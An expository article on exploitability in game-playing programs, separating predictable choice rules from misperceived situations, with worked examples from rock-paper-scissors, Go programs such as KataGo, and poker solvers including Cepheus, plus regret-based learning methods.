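# Exploiting What an Opponent Will Do and Exploiting What It Cannot See: Strategic Predictability and Representational Blind Spots in Game-Playing and Perception Systems

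## What does it mean for a player to be exploitable?

In game theory, a player is exploitable if an opponent who knows how it chooses could win more from it than they would if both sides played perfectly. Researchers use the idea to judge computer programs that play poker, chess, Go and similar games. Two different weaknesses can make a player exploitable. Its choices may be predictable, which lets an opponent prepare the right response in advance, or it may misjudge its situation and head into a loss while its own estimate still shows a comfortable win. Even a very strong player can have either weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes KataGo as the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far above human level but still loses to opponents trained specifically to beat it.

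Exploitability is most naturally defined for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is "pick rock, paper or scissors at random". In games with hidden cards, "situation" has to mean what the player can observe. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines an information state as the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, these histories differ only in the opponent's private cards. In chess and Go, the rules let both players see the whole board.

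Write $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the two sides use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A cautious first player looks for the policy with the best worst case, and a cautious second player tries to hold the first to as little as possible. In a finite zero-sum game these two efforts meet at a single number, the *value* of the game:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

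A pair of policies that reaches this point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The *best response* to a policy is whatever does best against that one policy, with no regard for how it would fare against anything else. *Exploitability* is then the gap between the value of the game and what a player gets when it faces its best response:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

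*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) expresses the same quantity from the opponent's perspective, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff.

### A biased rock-paper-scissors bot

A rock-paper-scissors bot might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is 0 because the rules favor neither player.

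| Opponent always plays | Wins | Ties | Losses | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every round. Mixing in any other option lowers the average gain below 0.25, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. A bot that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because any opponent wins, ties and loses against it equally often. Even an opponent that knows the policy exactly gains nothing on average.

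Published figures aren't always directly comparable, because conventions differ. *Exploitability* often describes a pair of policies, one for each seat. Timbers and colleagues average the two players' shortfalls, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds them. With the biased bot in both seats, averaging gives 0.25 and adding gives 0.5. Under either convention, zero means the policies are in equilibrium.

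A player with zero exploitability is guaranteed not to lose on average, but it may win little even against a weak opponent. The equal-thirds bot only ties on average with an opponent that always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. Timbers and colleagues found the same problem in Leduc poker, a small version of poker used for research, where a policy very close to equilibrium won only about 30% of the available reward against a highly exploitable learned agent. To win the rest, a player has to move away from equilibrium and towards the best response, which usually makes the player exploitable too. Always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 points a round against the biased bot, but would lose one point a round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

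In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response by searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at about the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. They estimate that Go has around $10^{170}$. For larger games, they train an attacker to approximate the best response. Once one player's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. In Leduc poker, against an opponent that moved at random, the attacker recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the exact best-response value, depending on whether it stored its estimates in a neural network or a table. It took 150 seconds, compared with 30 millionths of a second for the exact method, so it is useful only where exact calculation is impractical.

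A trained attacker gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If the attack fails, the victim may be sound or the attacker may have learned badly, so failure is rather weak evidence of safety. The same researchers ran into this problem in chess, where their attacker beat an early version of a program but failed against later ones. They suspected that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no success to learn from.

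### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go given only the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes it as the first system that was both general and strong, whereas earlier programs relied on methods built for a single game. KataGo follows the same design with many improvements.

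The program is built around a neural network with two outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The *policy head* produces $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each legal move, which is in effect a list of moves worth considering. The *value head* produces $v$, an estimate of how the game will end from this position. The value head is the program's *evaluator*, the learned part that estimates how good a situation is.

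The program could simply play the policy head's favourite move. It does better with *search*, which tries out sequences of moves in advance and judges where they lead. The method is Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with the current position and grows by one position at a time. On each pass the program walks down from the top, and at every position already in the tree it follows the move $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the score as

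$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average of the evaluations collected so far below that move, $P(c)$ is the probability from the policy head, and $N(c)$ counts the earlier passes that went through the move. The first term favours moves with high average evaluations. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability and few passes. Suppose 100 passes have gone through a position. A move with a policy probability of 0.5 and 60 of those passes has a bonus of about 0.09, while an untried move with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.11. The bonus for a low-probability move therefore catches up slowly, and the lower the probability, the longer the search takes to try the move.

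When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, takes the value head's estimate of it, and updates the averages along the path. After many passes, the program usually plays the move it explored most often.

Each such pass is a *visit*, and visits per move are the usual measure of how much a program searches. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, distinguishes visits from "playouts", which are only the new passes made on the current turn. Visits also include earlier work that still applies. If 50 positions from the previous turn's tree remain relevant after the opponent's reply, a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new playouts. Tseng and colleagues treat 64 visits per move as the point at which a late-2023 KataGo becomes superhuman.

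This is a small amount of search by the standards of older chess programs. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the day. AlphaZero still won their match without losing a game. It made up for the smaller search by choosing better which positions to examine, so its play depends heavily on the network's accuracy.

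That judgement comes from *self-play*, training by playing games against copies of oneself. Both sides choose their moves by search. After each game, the training procedure shifts the value head's estimates towards the actual result and the policy head's probabilities towards the distribution of moves that the search settled on. Search plus network plays better than the network alone, so the network is always learning from a slightly stronger player than itself. KataGo's creator describes this loop in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The value head learns more slowly than the policy head because each game gives it only one result, win or loss, but yields useful information about moves on many turns. Wu's 2019 training run used about 4.2 million games.

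Self-play searches for weaknesses, because the next version of a program must learn to counter any trick that the current version finds against its own copy. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. But the program's only opponent is nearly identical to itself, so it trains only on positions that two such players reach.

### The rules of Go that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing *stones* on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed, though they can be captured and removed. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other.

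Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along a line form a connected group; diagonal neighbours do not count. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls this a "string" and keeps "group" for a looser cluster.) The empty points directly next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. The stones in a connected group share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A player can therefore lose a large group in a single move, and usually loses the game as a result.

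An *eye* is an empty space enclosed by a group. Normally a player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group with two separate eyes is *alive*, or permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, and filling either one alone is illegal. A group that cannot make two eyes or escape is *dead*, even while its stones are still on the board.

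In a *capturing race*, two neighbouring groups of opposite colours each lack two eyes and can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest cases, the players can work out the winner by counting liberties. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins, but if one has five and the other four, the group with five wins regardless of who moves first. Shared liberties and eyes complicate the count, but a mistake of one liberty can still change which group is captured.

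*Handicap stones* even out a game of Go between unequal players. The weaker player takes Black and, under the rules of the American Go Association (1991), places two to nine stones before White's first move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

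### When winning goes in circles

Ratings such as Elo, the system used in chess, rank all players on a single scale. They work well when results are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Results are non-transitive when C beats A instead. The biased bot is part of such a cycle, since constant paper beats the bot, the bot beats constant scissors, and constant scissors beats constant paper. Constant paper works against this particular opponent, but that doesn't make it the better player.

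To tell whether an attacker is exploiting its victim or has outplayed it, Wang and colleagues check whether it also beats the people the victim beats, as a player who wins by general skill should. Their attacker defeats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so by this test it is exploiting KataGo.

The significance of such a cycle depends on the strength of the players involved. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that the strategies in many games form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing overall strength and width representing the extent of cycles. Its experiments found this shape in nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in real-world chess, partly by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy. Cycles are common in the wide middle of the top and need no special explanation there. They should become scarce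 towards the upper tip, so if this picture is right, superhuman programs should be almost free of them. A cycle that includes both an amateur and a superhuman program is therefore much harder to explain as a clash of styles.

Even so, a cycle shows only that an exploit exists, and exploitability measures only how much a player can lose to it. The measure is even cruder in chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong program with one losing line and a program that resigns every game are both maximally exploitable, because a best response beats either of them every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs, which at least separates a well-hidden weakness from an obvious one. Neither measure identifies the cause of the weakness. A poker program that bluffs too often and one that mistakes a flush for a pair could lose the same number of chips to their best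 responses, but the fix for the first program's bluffing would not correct the second's misreading of its cards.

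## How does a predictable choice differ from a misperceived situation?

To pick an action, a player first turns the true situation into an internal description, such as "I hold a pair" or "this group is alive", usually with an estimate of the situation's value. It then chooses an action based on that description. The poker program that mistakes a flush for a pair goes wrong at the first step, and the one that bluffs too often goes wrong at the second.

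*Strategic predictability* is a flaw in how a player chooses its actions, and it arises when an opponent knows how the player will choose. A better choice rule removes it without changing what the player perceives. A *representational blind spot* is a flaw in how the player represents or evaluates situations, so that it treats them as alike, or misjudges them, when they require different actions. This can happen even with complete information. For example, a Go program receives the exact position of every stone, but its network can still misevaluate the position.

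### A game with two situations

A toy game, built from the standard definitions, shows how the two faults combine. An opponent picks situation A or situation B, and the player then answers "left", which is correct in A, or "right", which is correct in B. The player scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the opponent wants the score to be as low as possible. The opponent knows the player's policy but cannot predict the result of a coin toss.

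A player who can tell A from B answers correctly every time and so guarantees itself a payoff of 1. A player who can't tell them apart and always answers left guarantees itself only 0, because the opponent will pick B. If this second player instead answers left with probability $p$, its average payoff is $p$ in A and $1-p$ in B, and the opponent picks whichever is lower. The best it can do is $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/2.

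The player who always answers left therefore loses a full point compared with perfect play. The player can recover half a point by randomising, but needs better perception to recover the rest.

The same split works in any two-player zero-sum game. Write $G(\pi) = \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi, \pi_2)$ for the average payoff that a policy guarantees against its worst opponent. Let $\Pi_R$ be the set of policies that use only the player's own descriptions, so that two situations with the same description always get the same action probabilities. The best guarantee within that set is $v_R = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} G(\pi)$. The player's exploitability is then

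$$v^* - G(\pi) = \underbrace{(v^* - v_R)}_{\text{perception}} + \underbrace{(v_R - G(\pi))}_{\text{choice}}$$

Neither part can be negative, because $\Pi_R$ contains the player's own policy and is a subset of all policies. In the toy game, the formula gives $1 = 1/2 + 1/2$.

Randomising can recover at most the part of the loss that comes from predictable choices, while better perception can recover the whole loss. A player who learns to tell A from B, and acts on it, scores the full point without randomising.

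The formula needs one more condition to handle faulty values. Suppose a player can tell A from B but has its values reversed, so that it rates left above right in B and right above left in A. Reversing all its answers would give a perfect score, so the formula as it stands attributes the whole loss to choice. Yet the player's rule of taking the highest-rated action is sensible, but its ratings are wrong. Such cases count as blind spots if the values are also held fixed, so that $\Pi_R$ contains only policies that pick among the actions the player rates highest. The formula then attributes the whole loss to perception.

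### The split in real poker programs

Poker researchers have measured both parts. Two-player limit Texas hold'em was too large for them to solve directly, so they sorted hands into "buckets" and had the program treat every hand in a bucket alike, creating a deliberate blind spot. The usual method computed a near-equilibrium for a simplified game in which both players had this coarse view. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (2012), Johanson, Bard and colleagues kept the coarse view for only one player and trained it against an opponent that could use every distinction the rules allow. This finds the least exploitable policy that the coarse description can express, and the amount an opponent can still win from that policy is the perception part.

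The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of a hand) per game. The small hold'em game has only two rounds of betting.

| Game and description | Exploitability of the usual policy | Choice part | Perception part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hold'em, 5 buckets | 143.9 | 62.6 | 81.3 |
| Small hold'em, 570 buckets | 102.9 | 77.5 | 25.4 |
| Texas hold'em, 10 buckets | 305.0 | 212.4 | 92.6 |
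| Texas hold'em, 9,000 buckets | 289.3 | 228.6 | 60.7 |
| Texas hold'em, a 2011 competition program | 104.4 | 63.2 | 41.2 |

The perception figures for Texas hold'em are upper estimates, because further training might have lowered them slightly. Even so, the choice rule caused more than half of the loss in each of those rows. These programs randomised their choices, but in proportions suited to an opponent with the same coarse view. With 10 buckets, the usual policy's exploitability fell to 277 early in training, then rose back to 305 as the policy fitted the simplified game more closely.

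The split also explains an odd result that Johanson and colleagues cite from earlier work on toy poker games, where a strictly finer description sometimes led to a more exploitable policy. Refining a description can only shrink the perception part, but under the usual method the choice part may grow by more, so the total rises. A very coarse description can do surprisingly well with a good choice rule. The best policy they found with two buckets was exploitable for 218.5, well below the usual policy with ten. How hands are grouped matters as well as the number of buckets. Across three ways of sorting hands into ten buckets, the exploitability of the best policy available differed by about 20 units.

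In Texas hold'em, the less exploitable 10- and 9,000-bucket policies lost by 17 to 26 units a game to the policies they improved on. Judging safety by direct matches would therefore have favored the wrong policies.

### Why the type of game matters

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo asked whether a chess position has an objective value, defined without reference to a "perfect player" or any other psychological notion. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translate his paper and correct several common accounts of it. Zermelo defined a winning position for White as one from which White can win however Black plays. László Kalmár later gave the clearest version of the resulting theorem, which states that every position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw that both can secure, and that a plan that depends only on the current position is enough to achieve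 that result.

The standard way to find such a plan is *backward induction*. The method starts with finished games, whose results are known, and works back one move at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for that player. It is a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. Once every position back to the opening has been marked, the plan consists of one best move for each position. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by this method to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, and they found that Zermelo, whom textbooks often credit, did not use it.

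The resulting policy is deterministic. An opponent with a complete copy of it would gain nothing, because each move on the list is good against every possible reply. Go belongs to the same class of games, provided "position" includes any history needed to apply the repetition rules. A perfect Go player could therefore be completely predictable and have zero exploitability.

Real Go programs are far from perfect in this sense, and predictability can hurt them by helping an opponent steer towards positions the programs misjudge. If a program always gives the same reply in the same position, an opponent that has once found a route to a position the program misjudges can repeat the game move for move. Varying the replies blocks that route but doesn't improve the program's judgement, so it helps little if many other routes lead to similar positions.

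The toy game is also of this type, since the player moves second and the rules let it see the situation. A player who can tell the situations apart is entirely predictable and loses nothing by it. Flipping a coin helps only a player who can't tell them apart, as a hedge against not knowing which situation it is in.

If one rule changes so that the player must answer without seeing the situation, the game has hidden information, and the most any player can guarantee drops from 1 to 1/2.

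| Player | Guarantee | Loss if the rules show the situation | Loss if the rules hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers left | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sees and answers correctly | 1 | 0 | not possible |

When the situation is hidden, the coin-tosser plays perfectly, and the player who always answers left loses only because they are predictable. A blind spot is a failure to use a distinction that the rules make available, so not knowing an opponent's cards doesn't count as one.

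Games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, work the same way, because each player must act without seeing the other's choice. In all these games, predictability hurts even a player with perfect perception. For example, if a poker player reads every hand correctly but bets only with strong ones, the opponent can learn to fold whenever that player bets.

### Players with different pictures of the game

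Ordinary game theory assumes that every player knows what game they are playing. Several branches of the field drop that assumption, and together they cover most of the ways a player can misunderstand its situation.

Hypergame theory, which Bennett introduced in the late 1970s, gives each player its own version of the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as $H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N})$, where $N$ is the set of players and $G_i$ is the game as player $i$ perceives it: who is playing, what each can do and which outcomes each prefers. A player may leave out something real, add something that isn't there or get a detail wrong.

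The running example is rock-paper-scissors between one player who knows all three moves and a second who does not recognise scissors as a move. With the usual scoring, paper looks safe to the second player, since it beats rock and ties with itself. If the second player therefore always plays paper, the first can win every round with scissors, and the second loses a point each time.

The formula for the split also applies here. Limited to rock and paper, the second player would do best to play rock a third of the time and paper the rest, which holds the average loss to 1/3 of a point. Randomising could therefore save 2/3 of a point, and only noticing scissors could save the remainder. But the second player has no reason to randomise, because in the game it sees, paper is never worse than rock, and playing rock a third of the time would seem to lose points for no gain. If the player's valuations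 are held fixed along with its description of the game, the whole loss is due to perception.

In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that they perceive the game differently. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does, and can reason about the other's mistaken view of the game. An attacker who sets out to exploit a blind spot is playing at the second level. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) models deception at this level, with one player aware of the other's misperception, and also tracks how the deceived player's perception changes during play.

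Related work covers *unawareness*, where a player cannot consider some of what might happen. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give a small example with players A and B. A can stop the game at once, which gives each player 1 point, or pass the move to B. B then has two options, one that leaves A with nothing and one that gives A more than stopping would. If A does not know that the second option exists, A stops. The usual definition of equilibrium, in which everyone responds to the others' actual strategies, no longer fits, because A would pass if it knew B intended to choose the second option. Halpern and Rêgo replace it with one in which a player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe it is playing, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

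Unawareness differs from ordinary hidden information. A poker player doesn't know which hand the opponent holds but knows every hand it could be, whereas an unaware player doesn't know all the possibilities. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2023), a player's information determines which game trees the player is aware of, as well as which points in a tree seem possible.

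Halpern and Rêgo extend the idea to chess, where players know all the legal moves but not all their consequences. They model this with a "virtual move", which stands for a continuation the player can't work out and carries the player's own estimate of its payoff. They compare it to the way a chess program searches to a certain depth and then evaluates the resulting position. On this account, the program's evaluator stands in for the part of the game the program doesn't search, and errors in the evaluator amount to false beliefs about payoffs.

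The economist Philippe Jehiel explains where such false beliefs could come from. A complicated game contains too many situations for anyone to gather enough experience of each, so people pool them. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, describes a player who sorts situations into *analogy classes* and learns only how others behave on average in each class. The player then chooses a best response as if that average held in every situation in the class. In simplified notation, the expected behaviour in a class $\alpha$ is

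$$\beta(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{h \in \alpha} P(h)\,\sigma(h)}{\sum_{h \in \alpha} P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that play reaches situation $h$ and $\sigma(h)$ is what the other player really does there. Suppose an opponent always goes left in situation X and right in situation Y, and X comes up nine times as often. A player who pools the two expects left 90% of the time in both. That is nearly right in X and badly wrong in Y. Common situations dominate the average, so the errors are largest in rare ones.

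Jehiel's player can still see its own situation clearly and act differently in X and Y, but it pools its expectations about others and so misjudges the value of its moves. Jehiel's original paper, *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005), applied the idea to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass and let the stakes grow. By backward induction, the first player should end the game immediately, because the last player will certainly take the money, the player before that will anticipate it, and so on back to the start. A player who knows only the opponent's average rate of passing doesn't see this chain and may pass for many rounds. Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, show that pooling can also lead players to bet against each other in zero-sum games, where one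 side's expected gain has to be the other's loss.

Outside zero-sum games, coarse pooling does not always hurt a player. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that in Jehiel's original paper, players who can choose their own classes need not choose the finest ones. In a zero-sum game, however, a coarser description can never raise the best payoff a player can guarantee, because it only removes available policies.

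Jehiel and Samet's *Valuation Equilibria* applies the same kind of pooling to a player's own moves. The player groups its moves into similarity classes, gives each class a single value and always picks a move from the class with the highest value. Each value must equal the player's average payoff when play passes through that class.

An average of this kind can be correct and still be exploitable. Suppose a player puts 100 kinds of position into one class, all equally common in ordinary play. It wins from 99 of them and loses from the other, so it values the class at 0.99. That estimate is right against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who can steer every game into the losing kind wins every time, while the player still rates its chances at 99%. The average no longer applies because the opponent has changed how often each kind of position comes up.

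### Is a misjudgement just another predictable choice?

An opponent who knows that a Go program always misjudges a certain kind of group can predict its mistakes, so one could argue that a blind spot is just another form of predictability. The mathematics partly supports this objection, because exploitability depends only on what a player does in each true situation. In the toy game, a player who can't tell A from B and always answers left has the same policy as one who sees the difference and always answers left anyway. They lose equally badly to the same opponent, and an observer couldn't distinguish them by watching them play.

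Every best response relies on knowing what the victim will do, whatever the reason for the victim's behaviour. A predictable choice and a misperceived situation differ in which single change would remove the loss. A new choice rule gets the stubborn player the full point but the blind player only half. The biased rock-paper-scissors bot has nothing to misperceive, and a new choice rule removes its whole loss.

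In this test, a repair to perception has to include a choice rule that uses it, because sight alone does not help the blind player if it continues to answer left regardless. Some losses could also be removed by either kind of repair. A Go player that misreads capturing races might, in principle, follow a plan that never allows one to start. If that plan still secured the value of the game, the perception part of the player's loss would be zero even though it misreads races as badly as before. Finding the plan would be hard, because the player's own estimates do not show what to avoid, just as the rock-paper-scissors player has no warning about scissors.

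The answer also depends on where one separates describing a situation from choosing an action. An analyst who treated a program's entire neural network as its choice rule would find no blind spots. For a program like KataGo, it makes more sense to count the value head's estimates as part of the description and the final selection of a move as part of the choice. The policy head is harder to place because it both reads the position and proposes moves. Search is also hard to place because it is part of how the program chooses but corrects the values on which the choice rests. In the toy game, one can replace the description and the choice rule separately and compare the scores, but in a trained program the two are so entangled that this comparison requires indirect tests.

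## How are predictable strategies exploited, and what repairs them?

An opponent exploits a player that sees its situation correctly by counting how often the player takes each action and playing a best response to those frequencies. Suppose the biased rock-paper-scissors bot has played ten rocks, five papers and five scissors. From these counts, an opponent would expect to gain 0.25 points a round by playing paper, which happens to be the true value. Counts from a few rounds can be far off. After one round, an opponent relying on them would conclude that the bot always plays the same move.

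Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, built a program for limit Texas hold'em that allows for this. It starts from the assumption that the opponent plays an approximate equilibrium, and adds a few imaginary observations at equilibrium frequencies to the real ones. Its estimate of the probability of action $a$ at a given point in the betting is

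$$\alpha_a = \frac{5\,p^*_a + c_a}{5 + \sum_{a'} c_{a'}}$$

where $c_a$ is the number of times the opponent has taken the action there, $p^*_a$ is the equilibrium probability, and 5 is the number of imaginary observations. For the bot's 20 rounds, the formula gives rock a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.5.

Hidden cards make the counting harder because the program sees an opponent raise but not the opponent's cards. If an equilibrium strategy would raise with 50% of hands and the opponent raises with only 30%, the program assumes these are the best 30%. It then computes a best response to the whole model and repeats the calculation every 50 hands.

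The researchers compared this exploiter with a near-equilibrium program that does not adjust to how its opponent plays. The figures are winnings per hand, measured in small bets (the fixed bet in the early rounds).

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Always calls | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2, 2008 competition | 0.64 | 0.81 |
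| Dr. Sahbak, 2008 competition | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot, 2009 competition | 0.55 | 1.05 |

The exploiter spent the first 1,000 of every 3,000 hands playing exactly like the other program to gather data, so its later advantage was larger than these averages. But the researchers had chosen the competition programs because they had done poorly, and the model could be wrong even against weak opponents. Against the player that always raises, the exploiter's win rate fell for several hundred hands before it recovered. In one of those hands, it raised on the last round with very weak cards. It had few records of how this opponent responded to late raises, so its model fell back on equilibrium play and wrongly predicted folds.

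### Mixing at equilibrium frequencies

In rock-paper-scissors the safe frequencies are equal thirds. In poker they are less obvious, but a small example shows how to find them.

Two players have reached the last round of betting with 2 chips in the pot. The first player is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a hopeless one, and may bet 2 chips. The second player must call or fold to a bet without knowing which hand it is. If the first player doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot.

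Let $q$ be the share of the first player's bets that are bluffs. Calling wins 4 chips against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 2 against a strong hand, for an average of $4q - 2(1-q) = 6q - 2$. Folding gains nothing, so the two replies are equally good when $q = 1/3$. The first player achieves this by betting every strong hand and half of the hopeless ones.

| Hopeless hands the first player bluffs with | Opponent's best reply | First player's average winnings |
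|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | 1 chip |
| Half | Calling and folding do equally well | 1.5 chips |
| All | Always call | 1 chip |

The first player reads its cards perfectly in every row, so the half chip comes entirely from the choice rule. An opponent that knows the player bluffs with half of its hopeless hands gains nothing, because it doesn't know which kind of hand it faces. The same holds for any equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, since no reply can push the policy's average payoff below the value of the game.

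Computers can now find such a policy for a poker game that people play, two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes and cap the number of raises. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 *Science* article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a policy called Cepheus with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The computation took 200 machines 68.5 days and covered the full game, whereas earlier programs grouped similar hands together.

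The researchers call the game "essentially" solved, a term they define in terms of a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00064$ big blinds. An opponent who plays the perfect counter-policy and has an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per hand would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

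Cepheus also gave the researchers a near-perfect opponent for older programs. The figures are again in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program was the most exploitable, yet it lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 and 2008 programs did. A best response would have won about 23 times as much from it as Cepheus won.

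### Learning during the match

A player who doesn't know the equilibrium frequencies can adjust its play from round to round using *no-regret learning*, which comes with a performance guarantee. A player's *regret* for an action is how much better the player would have done so far by always playing that action. One simple method, *regret matching*, plays each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it plays all actions with equal probability.

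The table follows a regret-matching player for four rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order, and the score is the average for the player's mix.

| Round | Player's mix | Opponent plays | Score | Regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Rock | 1 | −1, 1, −3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 1, 1, −2 |
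| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Rock | 1/2 | 1/2, 3/2, −7/2 |

After the first rock, only paper has positive regret, so the player switches to it completely. In round 3, paper loses a point where rock would have won one, so the regret for rock rises by 2 and the player starts to choose rock some of the time. By round 5, the player chooses rock a quarter of the time and paper three quarters of the time.

Bowling and colleagues produced Cepheus with a variant of this method that plays against itself and keeps separate regrets for every decision point in the game. It resets negative regrets to zero after each round, so an action with a bad record returns as soon as it proves useful. In the table, scissors would have come back in round 4 with probability 1/4.

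Self-play of this kind leads to an equilibrium because low regret limits how exploitable the players' average policies are. Suppose both players end with an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ a round, and the first player's average payoff was $\bar u$. Let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the policies that reproduce their average play. The second player's low regret means no policy could have held $\bar\pi_1$ below $\bar u - \varepsilon$. The first player's low regret means no policy could have earned more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against $\bar\pi_2$, so the value of the game is at most $\bar u + \varepsilon$. The policy $\bar\pi_1$ therefore has an exploitability of at most $2\varepsilon$.

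*Multiplicative weights*, a related method, has an especially simple bound on regret. Each round gives the player a loss between 0 and 1, with 0 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 1 for a defeat. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss that action would have brought and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

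To see why this works, follow the total weight $W$, which starts at the number of actions $N$. After $T$ rounds, the best fixed action has a total loss of $L^*$ and a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $W$ is at least that large. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits $W$ from above to $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $L$ is the player's own total loss, averaged over its random choices. Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives

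$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, total regret is at most about 23, or 0.023 a round.

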